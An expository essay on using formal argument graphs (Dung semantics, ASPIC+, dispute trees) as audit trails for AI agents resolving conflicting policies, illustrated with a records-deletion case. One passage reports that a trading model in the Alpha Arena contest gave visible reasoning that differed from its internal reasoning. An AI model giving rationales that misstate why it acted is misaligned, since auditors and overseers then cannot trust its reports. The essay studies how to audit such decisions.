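# Argument graphs as audit trails for AI decisions under conflicting policies

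## Policy conflicts, argument graphs and what an audit trail must do

In an argument graph, each node is a reason for some conclusion, each arrow is an objection from one reason to another, and a fixed rule determines which reasons survive. Computer scientists have studied these graphs since about 1990, under the name formal argumentation, mostly as a way to draw conclusions from incomplete or contradictory information. Organizations that let AI agents act for them face a related problem. Their policies (their written rules and documents) sometimes conflict, the agent has to decide which one prevails, and compliance staff may have to check that decision months later. A graph stored with the decision might serve as an audit trail, a record that lets someone who took no part in the decision reconstruct and test it.

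Suppose a customer asks a firm's AI agent to delete their records. Five reasons bear on the request, and one concerns a legal hold, an instruction to preserve records because of a lawsuit or investigation.

| | Reason | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | Delete the records, because the privacy policy requires deletion on request. | nothing |
| B | Keep them, because the retention policy keeps invoices for seven years. | A |
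| C | These records are chat transcripts, not invoices. | B |
| D | Keep them, because a legal hold covers this customer. | A |
| E | The firm has released the hold. | D |

Most readers will conclude that the agent should delete the records. The formal theory gives the same answer by a procedure anyone can repeat, which matters more with fifty reasons than with five.

### How the graph yields an answer

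*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) defines an *argumentation framework* as a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. An *argument* is a reason for a conclusion, treated as a single node. An *attack* is a directed link from B to A, which means that accepting B counts against A. The calculation depends only on these links and not on the content of the arguments, so it uses the fact that B and D attack A but not the fact that A concerns privacy.

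A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another. The set {B, D} is conflict-free because both arguments are reasons to keep the records and neither attacks the other. But C attacks B, and nothing in {B, D} attacks C. Dung therefore also requires defence. A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. An *admissible* set is conflict-free and defends all of its own members. The deletion graph has exactly five: the empty set, {C}, {E}, {C, E} and {A, C, E}. The set {A, C} is not admissible because C attacks the retention policy argument, B, but nothing in the set attacks the legal hold argument, D.

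Five admissible sets are still too many for a decision. A *semantics* is the rule that picks out which arguments to accept, and the most cautious of Dung's rules gives the *grounded extension*. Write F(S) for the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged, and in a finite graph one finds it by starting with nothing and applying F until the set stops growing:

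1. F(∅) = {C, E}. The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only those arguments that have no attackers.
2. F({C, E}) = {A, C, E}. A has two attackers, and C attacks B while E attacks D. B and D stay out for good, because nothing attacks C or E.
3. F({A, C, E}) = {A, C, E}. Nothing changes, and the procedure stops.

A is in the grounded extension, so the agent should delete. A is accepted despite two objections because accepted arguments attack both of them, a pattern the literature calls *reinstatement*. C and E only counter objections to deletion and give no reason to delete.

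The same result can also be written with labels. In *An introduction to argumentation semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin (2011) label each argument "in", "out" or "undecided". An argument may be "in" only if all its attackers are out, and "out" only if at least one attacker is in. So C and E are in, B and D are out, and A is in. These conditions are meant to ensure that neighbouring arguments explain every acceptance and rejection, so an auditor can check one label at a time. But a labelling that accepts E, rejects D and leaves A, B and C undecided also passes this check. The local conditions show only that the accepted arguments form an admissible set. Showing that the set is the grounded one, or that a particular argument belongs to the grounded set, requires something more, such as dispute trees, in which a proponent answers every possible objection.

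### A tie between two policies

Dung's other main rule can accept more arguments. It defines a *preferred extension* as an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. The deletion graph has only one, {A, C, E}, which is also its grounded extension. The two are always the same in a finite graph whose attacks form no cycles.

They differ when two policies directly conflict. Suppose the records really are invoices, so C drops out of the graph, and the privacy policy covers invoices too. Now A and B attack each other. E still has no attackers and still defeats D, so the first step gives {E}. A can enter only if something already in the set attacks B, but E does not attack B, and B's only attacker is A. The procedure therefore stops at {E}, and the grounded extension contains no answer to the customer's request.

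There are two preferred extensions, {A, E} and {B, E}. The agent deletes the invoices under one and keeps them under the other, and each set defends its members against every attack. An agent free to pick either could delete one customer's invoices on Monday and keep another's on Tuesday, and both decisions would fit the same graph. The textbook example of this kind of tie is the "Nixon diamond", which Dung also uses. Nixon was a Republican, so presumably not a pacifist, but he was also a Quaker, so presumably a pacifist.

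In *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, Rotolo and Sartor (2023) use the grounded extension. They follow earlier work suggesting that caution may be the most appropriate approach when norms conflict and none of the usual tie-breakers applies, namely preferring the norm from the higher authority, the later norm or the more specific one. Caution seems right for deletion in particular, since a firm can later delete what it keeps now but cannot recover what it has deleted. However, the agent learns from the grounded extension only that the policies do not settle the matter, so the firm needs a further instruction for such cases, such as passing them to a person.

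A priority would break the tie. If the firm ranks its retention policy above its privacy policy, A's attack on B fails, B's attack on A succeeds, and the grounded extension becomes {B, E}. An attack that still succeeds after priorities are applied is called a *defeat*. The ranking alone decides the outcome here, but a reader who sees only the remaining arrow from B to A cannot tell that A also attacked B.

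The choice of semantics still matters if the agent accepts only the arguments that all preferred extensions share. In the tie above, this gives {E}, the same as the grounded extension, but Dung notes that the two do not coincide in general. They differ if we add an argument G, "close the request without a reply, because no policy governs it", which both A and B attack, and an argument H, "the firm owes the customer a reply", which G attacks. Every preferred extension now contains H, because each contains either A or B, and both attack G. The grounded extension is still {E}, because it contains neither A nor B and so cannot defend H against G. The record should therefore name the rule the agent used, since an auditor who recomputes the outcome with a different rule may find an error where there is none, or miss one.

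### What the calculation leaves untested

Baroni and colleagues divide reasoning with argument graphs into three steps: building the arguments and attacks from a body of knowledge, applying a semantics, and reading off the conclusions. They concentrate on the semantics, which they say is better understood than the other two steps. The deletion example shows why that should worry an auditor. Without E, D stands and A falls. Without C, and with the other attacks unchanged, the retention policy wins. The decision therefore depends on two statements of fact, that these are transcripts and that the hold is over, and the procedure accepts both only because nobody has objected to them.

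A real dispute from 2025 has the same structure as A, D and E. OpenAI normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days unless the law required it to keep them. In May 2025, in a lawsuit by The New York Times and other news publishers, a US magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve them. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), its obligations under that order ended on 26 September. But the company continued to store a limited set of user data from April to September. *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), from the legal news service MLex, reports that under the deal OpenAI continued to preserve the output of certain agreed accounts and data held before 26 September, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

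An agent handling deletion requests that autumn might have used a graph in which node E was the claim "the hold is over". E would have been true for most conversations that users deleted in October. It could easily have been false for an American user's conversation from June and true for a German user's conversation from the same month. The graph would have looked the same in all these cases, and the computation would have returned "delete" each time. E needed a date, a region and an account type, or the graph needed a sixth argument attacking E on the ground that the release did not cover these particular records. Nothing in the graph would have shown that this argument was missing.

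### Explanation, justification and audit trail

People ask for the reasons behind an AI system's decision for different purposes, and the terms for those reasons have never been consistent. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) take an explanation to be the details and reasons a system gives an audience for its functioning and outputs. They note that the first expert systems offered only a trace of the inference rules behind a decision. Later writers also wanted the rationale for each step, which they called justification.

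*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) draws a sharper distinction that suits policy conflicts better. An *explanation* reports what happened in the process leading to the decision, and a *justification* gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to the people it affects. In the deletion case, an explanation might be that the agent looked up the privacy policy, queried the register of legal holds, found the entry closed and called the deletion tool. A justification might be that the customer was entitled to deletion and no exception applied. This justification can be entirely correct even if the agent never queried the register.

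A justification can also be deliberately misleading. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires nearby to support the local economy, but this may hide a wish to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. They also note that someone can justify a system by citing a norm that had no influence on its design, as long as the outcome happens to comply with that norm.

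Muralidharan and Savulescu nevertheless favour justification. They argue that understanding why a decision is correct serves goals such as procedural fairness, trustworthiness and the ability to contest a decision better than openness about an algorithm's inner workings does. This is plausible for a customer deciding whether to complain, but less so for compliance staff, who are also responsible for future requests. If an agent skipped the register and reached the correct decision by luck, it still has a fault that someone should repair.

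Legal theory, as Rotolo and Sartor describe it, separates the process by which a judge reaches a conclusion, including intuition and wrong turns, from the public justification, which usually comes afterwards and draws selectively on that process. They add that when a system reasons with explicit rules, the justification can use the same inferences that produced the outcome, whereas for an opaque machine-learning system someone has to construct the justification in parallel, as an imitation of reasoning that remains hidden. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) similarly divides argument-based explanations into those intrinsic to a system that itself works by argumentation and those that are post hoc, which may represent the underlying system completely or only approximately.

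An argument graph has the form of a justification because it presents the reasons for a decision and answers the reasons against it. Whether it also explains the decision depends on how it was produced, which a reader cannot tell from the graph alone.

An audit trail serves a different purpose from both, because it has to work for a reader who does not take the decision-maker's word. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines one as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical facts (which model, which data, which configuration) to the approvals and waivers that governed them. In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank investigates bad mortgage advice from its chatbot. The bank needs to know which version of the model was running, with which prompts and under whose approval, and a persuasive account of why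 the advice had seemed sensible would not help much. In many current deployments, the records of versions, prompts and approvals are scattered over experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

The same holds for agents that state their reasons as they act. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, observes that a rationale can convey why an agent claims to have acted but is not a record of why it acted. In Alpha Arena, a trading contest between such models, every order had a justification field, yet one model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. In the survey's example decision record, only the rationale and stated confidence rest on the agent's own account. An auditor can check the rest against internal records or outside confirmation, or by rerunning the step.

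Who wrote an entry therefore matters as much as what it contains. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, requires anyone who wants a claim about an agent checked to first specify the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The verdict is then that the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. In an invented teaching case, an agent's own log shows that a user confirmed an outgoing email in the chat window. The claim that the email met the firm's policy fails because the firm's authorization server, which should hold the formal approval, has none. Argument E should be checked in the same way. If the only evidence for "the firm has released the hold" is a line that the agent wrote, the auditor has learned only what the agent asserted. An entry in a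 register that the legal department maintains would be evidence from a source other than the agent.

Omissions can damage an audit trail as much as errors. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a policy depends on a certain field and no relevant entry contains it, nobody can decide compliance from the record, however many other events it lists. For example, a deletion log without the date the hold ended would be useless for checking D and E.

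### Four questions for any such record

Compliance staff with an argument graph in front of them need answers to four questions.

1. Does the decision follow from the graph?
2. Is the graph right and complete?
3. Did the graph determine the action?
4. Can staff find out at a reasonable cost?

Machines are good at checking whether the decision follows from the graph, because the check is a calculation. *Brain API* (2026), which describes a software layer that chooses among an agent's permitted capabilities, compares its decision records with the log of an ordinary checker that only admits or rejects what it is given. The decision records alone were enough to answer, on average, all six questions that an auditor might ask, while the log was enough to answer two. In all ten cases, the selection could be derived again from the record by taking the top-ranked candidate that had passed the policy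 check. The paper counts it as an advantage that the auditor needs neither the policies nor the original inputs for this. But without consulting the policies, the auditor can confirm only that the system chose properly among the candidates that the record lists as compliant, not that they were compliant.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes 2026) draws similar distinctions to the four questions, for institutional decisions in general. *Conformance* is what a generic mechanical check can establish, such as that no field is empty and that the parts agree. *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough for a reader to explain the decision, see its limits, derive it again and challenge it. Only a reader can judge this. *Fidelity* means that the record's account of the decision is true, so the listed evidence was the evidence considered and the cited rule was the rule applied. *Merits* concern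 whether the decision was right. Whether a graph is correct is largely a question of merits, and whether it determined the action is a question of fidelity. The match is not exact, because recomputing an extension goes further than Brandes's conformance checks.

Brandes tried those checks on invented records with deliberate defects. Validation against the record format alone accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all blank. Stricter checks caught such gaps, but a false record passed all of them. No check that reads only the record can solve this problem, because it must treat a true record and a false one of the same form alike. Establishing whether the graph determined the action therefore requires evidence from outside the graph, including evidence of timing. US courts, for instance, distrust reasons that an agency gives only after it has acted.

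Reading a five-node graph takes a minute, but most of the effort of auditing it goes into checking its claims, so the total is easy to underestimate. To confirm C, someone has to open the records and see whether there are invoices among the transcripts, which is impossible once the agent has deleted the records.

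## Turning policy text into arguments and attacks

The deletion example came with its five reasons and their attacks already listed. *Structured argumentation* derives arguments and attacks from facts and rules. A modeller writes down the facts and rules, and software chains them into arguments and works out which arguments conflict. An auditor can then trace an arrow in the graph back to particular facts and rules and see where someone could have objected.

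### Building two arguments

*The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) sets out one of the main formalisms. ASPIC+ is a template for which the user supplies premises and rules. Premises are either *axioms*, which no argument may attack, or *ordinary premises*, which are open to attack. A *strict* rule guarantees its conclusion whenever its conditions hold, as in "bachelors are unmarried". A *defeasible* rule, written with the arrow ⇒, only creates a presumption, which suits policies because most of them have exceptions. An argument is either a single premise or a rule applied to the conclusions of smaller arguments.

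Two arguments of the deletion example look like this:

| Step | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The customer asked for deletion. | premise |
| A2 | A1 ⇒ delete the records. | rule r1, from the privacy policy |
| D1 | A hold notice names the customer. | premise |
| D2 | D1 ⇒ a legal hold covers the records. | rule r2, on the effect of notices |
| D3 | D2 ⇒ do not delete the records. | rule r3, from the legal hold policy |

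A2 is the argument previously called A, and D3 is the one called D.

An argument *undermines* another by contradicting one of its ordinary premises. C undermines B by contradicting the premise that the records are invoices. An argument *rebuts* another by contradicting the conclusion of a defeasible step, as D3 does to A2. An argument *undercuts* another if it has the conclusion that one of the other's defeasible rules does not apply in this case. E is best read as an undercut. The notice still names the customer after the firm has released the hold, so D1 remains true, but D1 no longer shows that a hold covers the records. E's conclusion is therefore "r2 does not apply here", and it attacks D at its second step. Strict steps cannot be attacked, because if the conclusion of a strict step is false, one of the claims it started from must be false too.

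An unlabeled arrow from E to D does not show which of these kinds of attack is meant, and each kind requires a different check. The attack here is on whether the notice still has any effect, so the auditor has to read the release. If the attack were on whether the notice names the customer, the auditor would read the notice instead.

The direction of an arrow can also depend on the modeller's choice. B's premise is that the records are invoices, and C's is that they are not. If both are ordinary premises, they undermine each other, and the arrow should run both ways. To get a one-way arrow from C to B, the modeller has to enter C's claim as an axiom or rank it above B's. An auditor most needs to check C's claim, by opening the records, but the modeller may have exempted it from challenge.

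*Assumption-based argumentation* is a sparser alternative. *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* (Toni, 2014) describes how the modeller marks certain statements as assumptions and gives each one a *contrary*. An argument attacks another only by deriving the contrary of one of its assumptions. D could rest on the assumption "the hold is still in force", with the contrary "the firm has released the hold", and E would attack D by establishing that contrary. Nothing can attack an argument that uses no assumptions. This has some appeal for auditing, since the list of assumptions shows every point open to objection. However, the basic framework has no separate ranking, so the modeller has to express a priority between policies through the rules and assumptions.

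### Attacks that a priority removes

A2 concludes that the agent should delete the records and D3 concludes that it should not, so each rebuts the other. Yet the five-node graph has an arrow only from D to A, which a ranking can explain. In ASPIC+, a rebutting or undermining attack succeeds as a defeat unless its target is strictly stronger than the attacker, while an undercutting attack succeeds whatever the ranking. If the legal hold outranks the privacy policy, D3 is stronger than A2, so A's attack on D fails and D's attack on A succeeds. The one-way arrow from B to A can arise in the same way.

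More exactly, X defeats Y if X undercuts Y, or if X rebuts or undermines Y at some step Y′ and X is not strictly weaker than Y′. X is compared only with the step it attacks. For example, an argument that no hold covers these records attacks D at D2, so the strength of the hold policy, r3, is irrelevant. Modgil and Prakken warn that formalisms that ignore the point of attack can accept contradictory conclusions.

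Modgil and Prakken define a *structured argumentation framework*, which contains the arguments, all the attacks between them and the ranking. From it they derive a plain graph of arguments and defeats, and they apply the semantics only to that graph. Dung called the arrows in the plain graph attacks, so a stored field labelled "attacks" could hold either all the attacks or only the defeats. A record that contains only the plain graph omits A's failed attack on D and the ranking that made it fail.

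The remaining arrow from D to A could then have arisen in several ways, all of which give the same grounded extension. If the firm ranks legal holds above its privacy policy, the auditor can ask who decided on that ranking. If the privacy policy itself exempts records under a hold, the arrow stands for an undercut, and the auditor should find the exemption in the policy's text. If the modeller entered the hold as an axiom and the duty to preserve records as a strict rule, A could not attack D, and the auditor should ask why the hold was beyond dispute.

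Storing the ranking of policies may still not be enough, because ASPIC+ compares arguments, and an argument can use several rules. In an example from Modgil and Prakken, a professor snores in a university library. One argument is that snoring is misbehaviour and that misbehaviour is grounds for denying access. The opposing argument is that professors may not be denied access. The rule that denies access for misbehaviour ranks highest, followed by the rule about professors and then the rule that snoring is misbehaviour. The premise that the person snores also ranks below the premise that the person is a professor. The *last-link* principle compares only the last defeasible rule in each argument, so the professor is denied access. The *weakest-link* principle considers all the uncertain parts of each argument, so the professor is allowed in.

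A and D have the same form. Suppose the firm has not released the hold, r3 outranks r1, r1 outranks r2, and the hold notice is a less certain premise than the customer's request. The agent should then keep the records under the last-link principle but delete them under the weakest-link principle. According to Modgil and Prakken, some have argued that the last-link principle suits legal and other normative rules, while the weakest-link principle seems to suit empirical generalisations. D mixes the two, since r3 is a policy and r2 is partly a claim about what a notice proves. The record therefore needs to include the principle used as well as the ranking.

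### An argument that nobody entered

In the five-node graph, the ranking of the hold against the privacy policy makes no difference, because E defeats D either way. The ranking matters once the graph includes a sixth argument, F: "the release covered only one of two holds." F undercuts E, since the release of one hold does not show that the customer's records are free of holds, and nothing attacks F. If the hold outranks the privacy policy, the grounded extension is now {C, D, F}, and the agent should keep the records. C and F enter first because they have no attackers. F defends D against E, so D enters next. A stays out because D defeats it and no accepted argument defeats D.

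| Ranking | Outcome without F | Outcome with F |
|---|---|---|
| Hold above privacy policy | delete | keep |
| No ranking | delete | no answer |
| Privacy policy above hold | delete | delete |

A careful reviewer might test the original decision by varying the ranking. Without F, the agent deletes the records under every ranking, so the decision would look robust. Recomputing the grounded extension would not reveal that F is missing either, because the decision can be wrong even if the extension was computed correctly.

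Structured argumentation helps with part of this problem. ASPIC+ requires the graph to contain every argument one can construct from the stored facts and rules. If the facts included the second hold and the rules covered partial releases, the software would have produced F. An auditor with the same inputs could regenerate the graph and notice if someone had dropped F. But if nobody entered the second hold, regenerating the graph produces the same five arguments.

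The auditor can also list the ordinary premises and defeasible rules in the accepted arguments, since these are the only points where those arguments could be attacked. For E, the list includes the step from "the firm recorded a release" to "the notice no longer has any effect". A reviewer who asks when that step would fail has a fair chance of thinking of a second hold, but someone still has to check the register to see whether there is one.

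A translation can omit rules as easily as facts. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, used language models to translate part of an Australian consumer protection code for telecommunications into defeasible rules. Automating this work is appealing because, according to anecdotal evidence they cite, an experienced coder manages only four or five pages a day. One translation they discuss, of a clause about closing complaints, consists of four permissions. The supplier may close a complaint if the consumer consents, or if the supplier has complied with any one of three other clauses. The translation omits the general rule that the supplier must not close complaints. Even if all four permissions are correct, a graph built from them would contain no argument against closing any complaint.

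Horner and colleagues therefore assess completeness separately by comparing all the rules from a passage with the passage, and they halve a translation's score if it fails. The same comparison would be useful in an audit, but it requires the original policy text and someone to read it.

Attacks can also be lost when a description in words is turned into a formal graph. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, model a dispute over a pedestrian who crossed at a red light and was hit by a car. They write that the two main claims, that the driver was at fault and that the pedestrian was, attack each other, but their formal list of attacks includes neither attack. The omission is harmless here because an unattacked argument, that the driver was speeding, defeats the claim against the pedestrian anyway. Readers can spot the gap because the paper also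 describes the attacks in words, but an agent's record may have no such description to compare with the graph.

### Who supplies the attacks and the priorities

Systems that apply argumentation to conflicting rules divide the work between people and software in different ways. *Using Argumentation Logic for Firewall Policy Specification and Analysis* (Bandara, Kakas and colleagues, 2006) analyses the rules that decide which network traffic a firewall lets through. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (Yu and Lu, 2024) extends LeSAC, a system that gives designers of autonomous vehicles legal explanations for their design decisions. The master's dissertation *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) deals with conflicts between *norms*, the obligations, prohibitions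 and permissions given to an agent.

| Work | Input | Source of the attacks | Source of the priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandara and colleagues | security requirements written as rules, and facts about the network | software, once administrators have defined which actions conflict | administrators |
| Yu and Lu | norms, legal and ethical principles, and accepted facts | software, from contradictory conclusions and a list of actions that cannot be combined | modellers, who rank the principles; designers' preferences break remaining ties |
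| Joyce | a finished graph of conflicts | whoever draws the graph | whoever chooses the scoring rule and ranks the norms |

A firewall goes through an ordered list of rules and applies the first one that matches. When administrators write this list by hand, nothing links a rule to the security requirement behind it. Bandara and colleagues instead have administrators state requirements such as "block any traffic" and "allow web requests to this server", and add that the permission takes precedence. A tool called GORGIAS then finds the arguments for allowing or blocking particular traffic. In a sample list of eleven rules, it found that a rule blocking web traffic to one server could never take effect, because earlier rules already covered the same traffic. Bandara and colleagues had not yet completed experiments on large sets of policies.

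Their definition of attack creates the hidden-priority problem. An objection counts as an attack only if it is stronger than the argument it opposes, so weaker objections never appear as attacks. But each priority is itself a named rule, which may have its own conditions, and it stays in the stored rule set. An auditor with both the rule set and the result can therefore look up why one requirement prevailed.

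LeSAC is based on ASPIC+ but allows only rebuttals. It treats all facts as accepted before the reasoning begins, so nobody can undermine a premise. In the deletion example, someone would have to settle beforehand whether the records are invoices, so C's attack would not appear in the graph. Yu and Lu also reject undercutting, because they see no basis in law for attacks that succeed regardless of priority. Anyone who claims that a norm does not apply must instead state a norm that has the opposite conclusion and is based on a higher principle.

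Van Berkel and Strasser (2022) make the opposite choice in *Reasoning With and About Norms in Logical Argumentation*. They prefer undercuts because a rebuttal opposes a conclusion without identifying what is wrong with the reasons for it. Their choice seems better for an audit trail, because treating E as an undercut points the auditor to the step from the notice to the hold, whereas treating it as a rival norm with a higher priority mainly adds another ranking to check.

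LeSAC's explanations can also leave out the priority that decided the case. In one example, a car with a passenger and a dog has an accident, and different norms call for protecting each of them. The formal explanation for protecting the passenger contains two norms and the principle that the safety of citizens' lives must be protected. It omits the argument for protecting the dog and the ranking that defeated it, although Yu and Lu say that a legal explanation should include the reasons for rejecting alternatives. In another example, a car swerves to avoid a dog and can hit either a tree or a street lamp. It hits the tree because the manufacturer prefers to spare the lamp. The formal explanation ranks citizens' safety above the principle protecting animals, but the manufacturer's preference appears only in Yu and Lu's commentary.

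Joyce starts from a graph in which a line connects any two norms that conflict. An algorithm colours the norms so that no connected pair shares a colour. A scoring rule then gives each colour a value, for example by counting how often its norms outrank norms they conflict with. The agent adopts the norms of the best-scoring colour. In a more elaborate version, a losing norm stays in force whenever the winning norm does not apply. That would suit legal holds, since the duty to delete should resume when the hold ends.

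Joyce proves that the basic method always yields an admissible set, but this guarantee is weak because all conflicts in the graph are mutual. Every norm counterattacks whatever attacks it, so any set of norms without internal conflicts is admissible. If the privacy policy and the retention policy conflict, adopting either one gives an admissible set. Only the scoring rule decides between them, and because it adds up scores across a colour, unrelated conflicts can affect the result. Suppose a legal hold outranks the privacy policy, which earns the hold's colour one point. If the privacy policy's colour also contains two unrelated norms that each outrank a norm in the hold's colour, it earns two points, and the agent drops the hold.

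Joyce's experiments use randomly generated graphs of 16 norms and measure how many norms survive and how they score, so they do not test whether the right policy wins. The proof of admissibility holds for any scoring rule, even one that reverses the intended priority, as the dissertation's formula for *lex posterior* does. Joyce describes *lex posterior* as the principle that newer norms take priority over older ones, but the formula gives a norm a point for each conflicting norm imposed later, and so favours the older norm.

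## Dispute trees as proof that a decision follows from the graph

Even if a stored graph contains the right arguments and the right arrows, an auditor still has to confirm that the decision follows from it. The auditor can recompute the grounded extension, which determines the status of every argument in the graph, or check a *dispute tree*, which records the defence of a single argument. The tree lists every objection to that argument and a reply to each, then every objection to those replies, and so on. The auditor can check the replies without having to find them.

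### The rules of the tree

Dung, Kowalski and Toni (2005), in *Dialectic proof procedures for assumption-based, admissible argumentation*, defined these trees for assumption-based argumentation. Čyras, Fan and colleagues, in *Assumption-Based Argumentation*, give a version for any argument graph. Each node belongs either to a proponent, who defends the argument at the root, or to an opponent, who attacks it. Both are roles in an imagined dispute. The arrows are those of the plain graph, so any ranking has already been applied. The tree follows four rules:

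1. The root is a proponent node with the argument in question.
2. Below each proponent node is one opponent node for every argument that attacks it.
3. Below each opponent node is exactly one proponent node, with an argument that attacks it.
4. There are no other nodes.

For A, the argument for deleting the customer's records, the tree has five nodes:

- A (proponent): delete the records, because the privacy policy requires it.
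  - B (opponent): keep them, because the retention policy covers invoices.
    - C (proponent): these are chat transcripts, not invoices.
  - D (opponent): keep them, because a legal hold covers this customer.
    - E (proponent): the firm has released the hold.

The opponent makes every possible attack, but the proponent needs only one reply to each, because an argument fails if any attacker survives, and one accepted counterattack is enough to remove an attacker. Every opponent node has a reply below it, so a branch can end only at a proponent argument with no attackers. The branches for A end at C and E, the two statements of fact on which the deletion depends.

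Čyras and colleagues apply such a tree to a real policy, the breakdown cover that the British building society Nationwide offered in 2016. The policy covered account holders travelling in any private car, but excluded cars not registered to the account holder unless the account holder was in the car at the time. In the example, an account holder, Mary, is travelling in a friend's car when it breaks down. The tree is a single branch of three nodes: Mary has cover; Mary has no cover, because the car is not registered to her; and the exclusion does not apply, because Mary was in the car. The branch ends there because the modellers entered Mary's presence in the car as a fact, not an assumption. An insurer who doubted that she was in the car could not object within this graph.

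### What a tree proves

The proponent may use the same argument more than once, so a tree can go on forever. This happens in the tie between the privacy and retention policies, where the records are invoices and A and B attack each other. B attacks A, and the proponent's only reply is A, which B attacks again. The proponent answers D with E each time D appears, but the branch that alternates between A and B never ends.

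An infinite tree can still prove something. Čyras and colleagues call a tree *admissible* if no argument appears on both sides, and *grounded* if it is finite. The proponent's arguments make up its *defence set*. Two theorems connect the trees to acceptance in a finite graph:

- An argument belongs to some admissible set exactly when it has an admissible dispute tree. The defence set of that tree is itself an admissible set.
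- An argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when it has a finite dispute tree. The defence set of that tree lies inside the grounded extension.

In the tie, the infinite tree for A has A and E on the proponent's side and B and D on the opponent's, so it is admissible and proves that {A, E} is an admissible set. A similar tree for B proves that {B} is admissible too.

Argument G, "close the request without a reply, because no policy governs it", has no admissible tree. Both A and B attack G. The proponent can answer B only with A. The proponent could answer A with D, but E attacks D and nothing attacks E, so the only workable reply to A is B. A and B then appear on both sides of the dispute. The proponent would be relying on two policies that contradict each other, so G belongs to no admissible set.

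In an admissible tree, every attacker of an argument in the defence set appears as an opponent node, and the proponent's reply below it also belongs to the defence set. So the set defends all its members. No member can attack another, because it would then also appear as an opponent node. Conversely, any admissible set that contains the argument gives an admissible tree with that argument at the root. Each proponent node has all its attackers as children, and each attacker has as its child a member of the set that attacks it. Such a member always exists because the set defends its members. Every opponent argument attacks the set and no member does, so no argument appears on both sides.

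The proof for finite trees follows the rounds used to compute the grounded extension. The last argument on each branch has no attackers, so it enters in the first round. An argument higher up enters no later than the round after the replies that defend it. Repeating this step up the tree shows that the root enters too. Conversely, suppose an argument entered in round five. The arguments from the first four rounds defend it, so the proponent can answer each of its attackers with one of them. Each reply comes from an earlier round than the argument it protects, so every branch ends.

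Dung and colleagues prove that a tree without infinite branches is always admissible, so finite trees need no separate test for arguments that appear on both sides. Suppose some argument X appeared on both sides. The proponent answers the opponent's X with some argument Y. Since Y attacks X, Y must also appear as an opponent node below the proponent's X. Y is then on both sides, one step further down, and the same reasoning applies to the reply to Y and to every reply after it, so the tree would have an infinite branch.

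An argument can have both an infinite dispute tree and a finite one. Suppose the records are transcripts, so that C attacks B again, and A and B still attack each other. The proponent can answer B with C, which ends the branch, or with A, which starts a loop. An auditor who received only the looping tree could not tell that A belongs to the grounded extension. Dung and colleagues point out that the tree contains one successful reply to each attack and omits the search for it, including other replies that would have worked.

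Software can look for a finite tree. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (2019) translates the dispute into input for a model checker, a program that tests whether a system satisfies a logical formula. The formula holds exactly when the proponent has a way to win that keeps every line of the dispute finite. An auditor could use this as a second check on the firm's own argumentation software.

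### Checking a certificate and finding one

A dispute tree is a *certificate*, evidence that lets a checker confirm a result without redoing the search for it. For an admissible tree, the defence set alone is enough. The checker goes through the list of attacks and marks every argument that a member of the set attacks. It then goes through the list again to confirm that every attacker of a member is marked and that no member is. For {A, C, E}, the checker marks B and D, which are the only attackers of any member.

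This check and the computation of the grounded extension both take *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the graph. The grounded extension is computed in rounds, and every round except the last adds at least one argument, so a graph with n arguments needs at most n + 1 rounds.

Finding an admissible set that contains a given argument is harder. Dvořák and Dunne, in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, use this problem to explain the class NP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short witness checkable in polynomial time, and here the witness is the admissible set. The problem is also *NP-complete*, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the open question of P versus NP.

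The firm's software can therefore do the search when the agent makes the decision, and the auditor only has to do the check. If the firm uses the grounded extension, this saves little computing, because recomputing the whole extension takes little computing too, but it can save a reviewer a lot of reading. In a graph with 200 arguments, the case for deletion might contain only three, and the reviewer would need to look only at those three and whatever attacks them.

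Building the arguments and attacks from rules and facts takes its own computation, which Dvořák and Dunne treat separately. An auditor who regenerates the graph has to do that computation too.

### Ruling out a rival outcome

A customer or a regulator may also ask whether the same graph would have supported the opposite decision. A successful defence of A does not answer that question. *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation* (Ho and Schlobach, 2025) gives an example with contradictory university records. The records show that Victor teaches a graduate course and both teaches and assists on an undergraduate course. Anyone who teaches a graduate course is a full professor and therefore a researcher, while a teaching assistant can be neither a researcher nor a lecturer. The proponent claims that Victor is a researcher. The opponent objects that Victor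 is a teaching assistant, the proponent replies that Victor is a lecturer and so cannot be a teaching assistant, and the opponent concedes. Yet the same reasoning can defend the claim that Victor is a teaching assistant. Ho and Schlobach conclude only that Victor is possibly a researcher.

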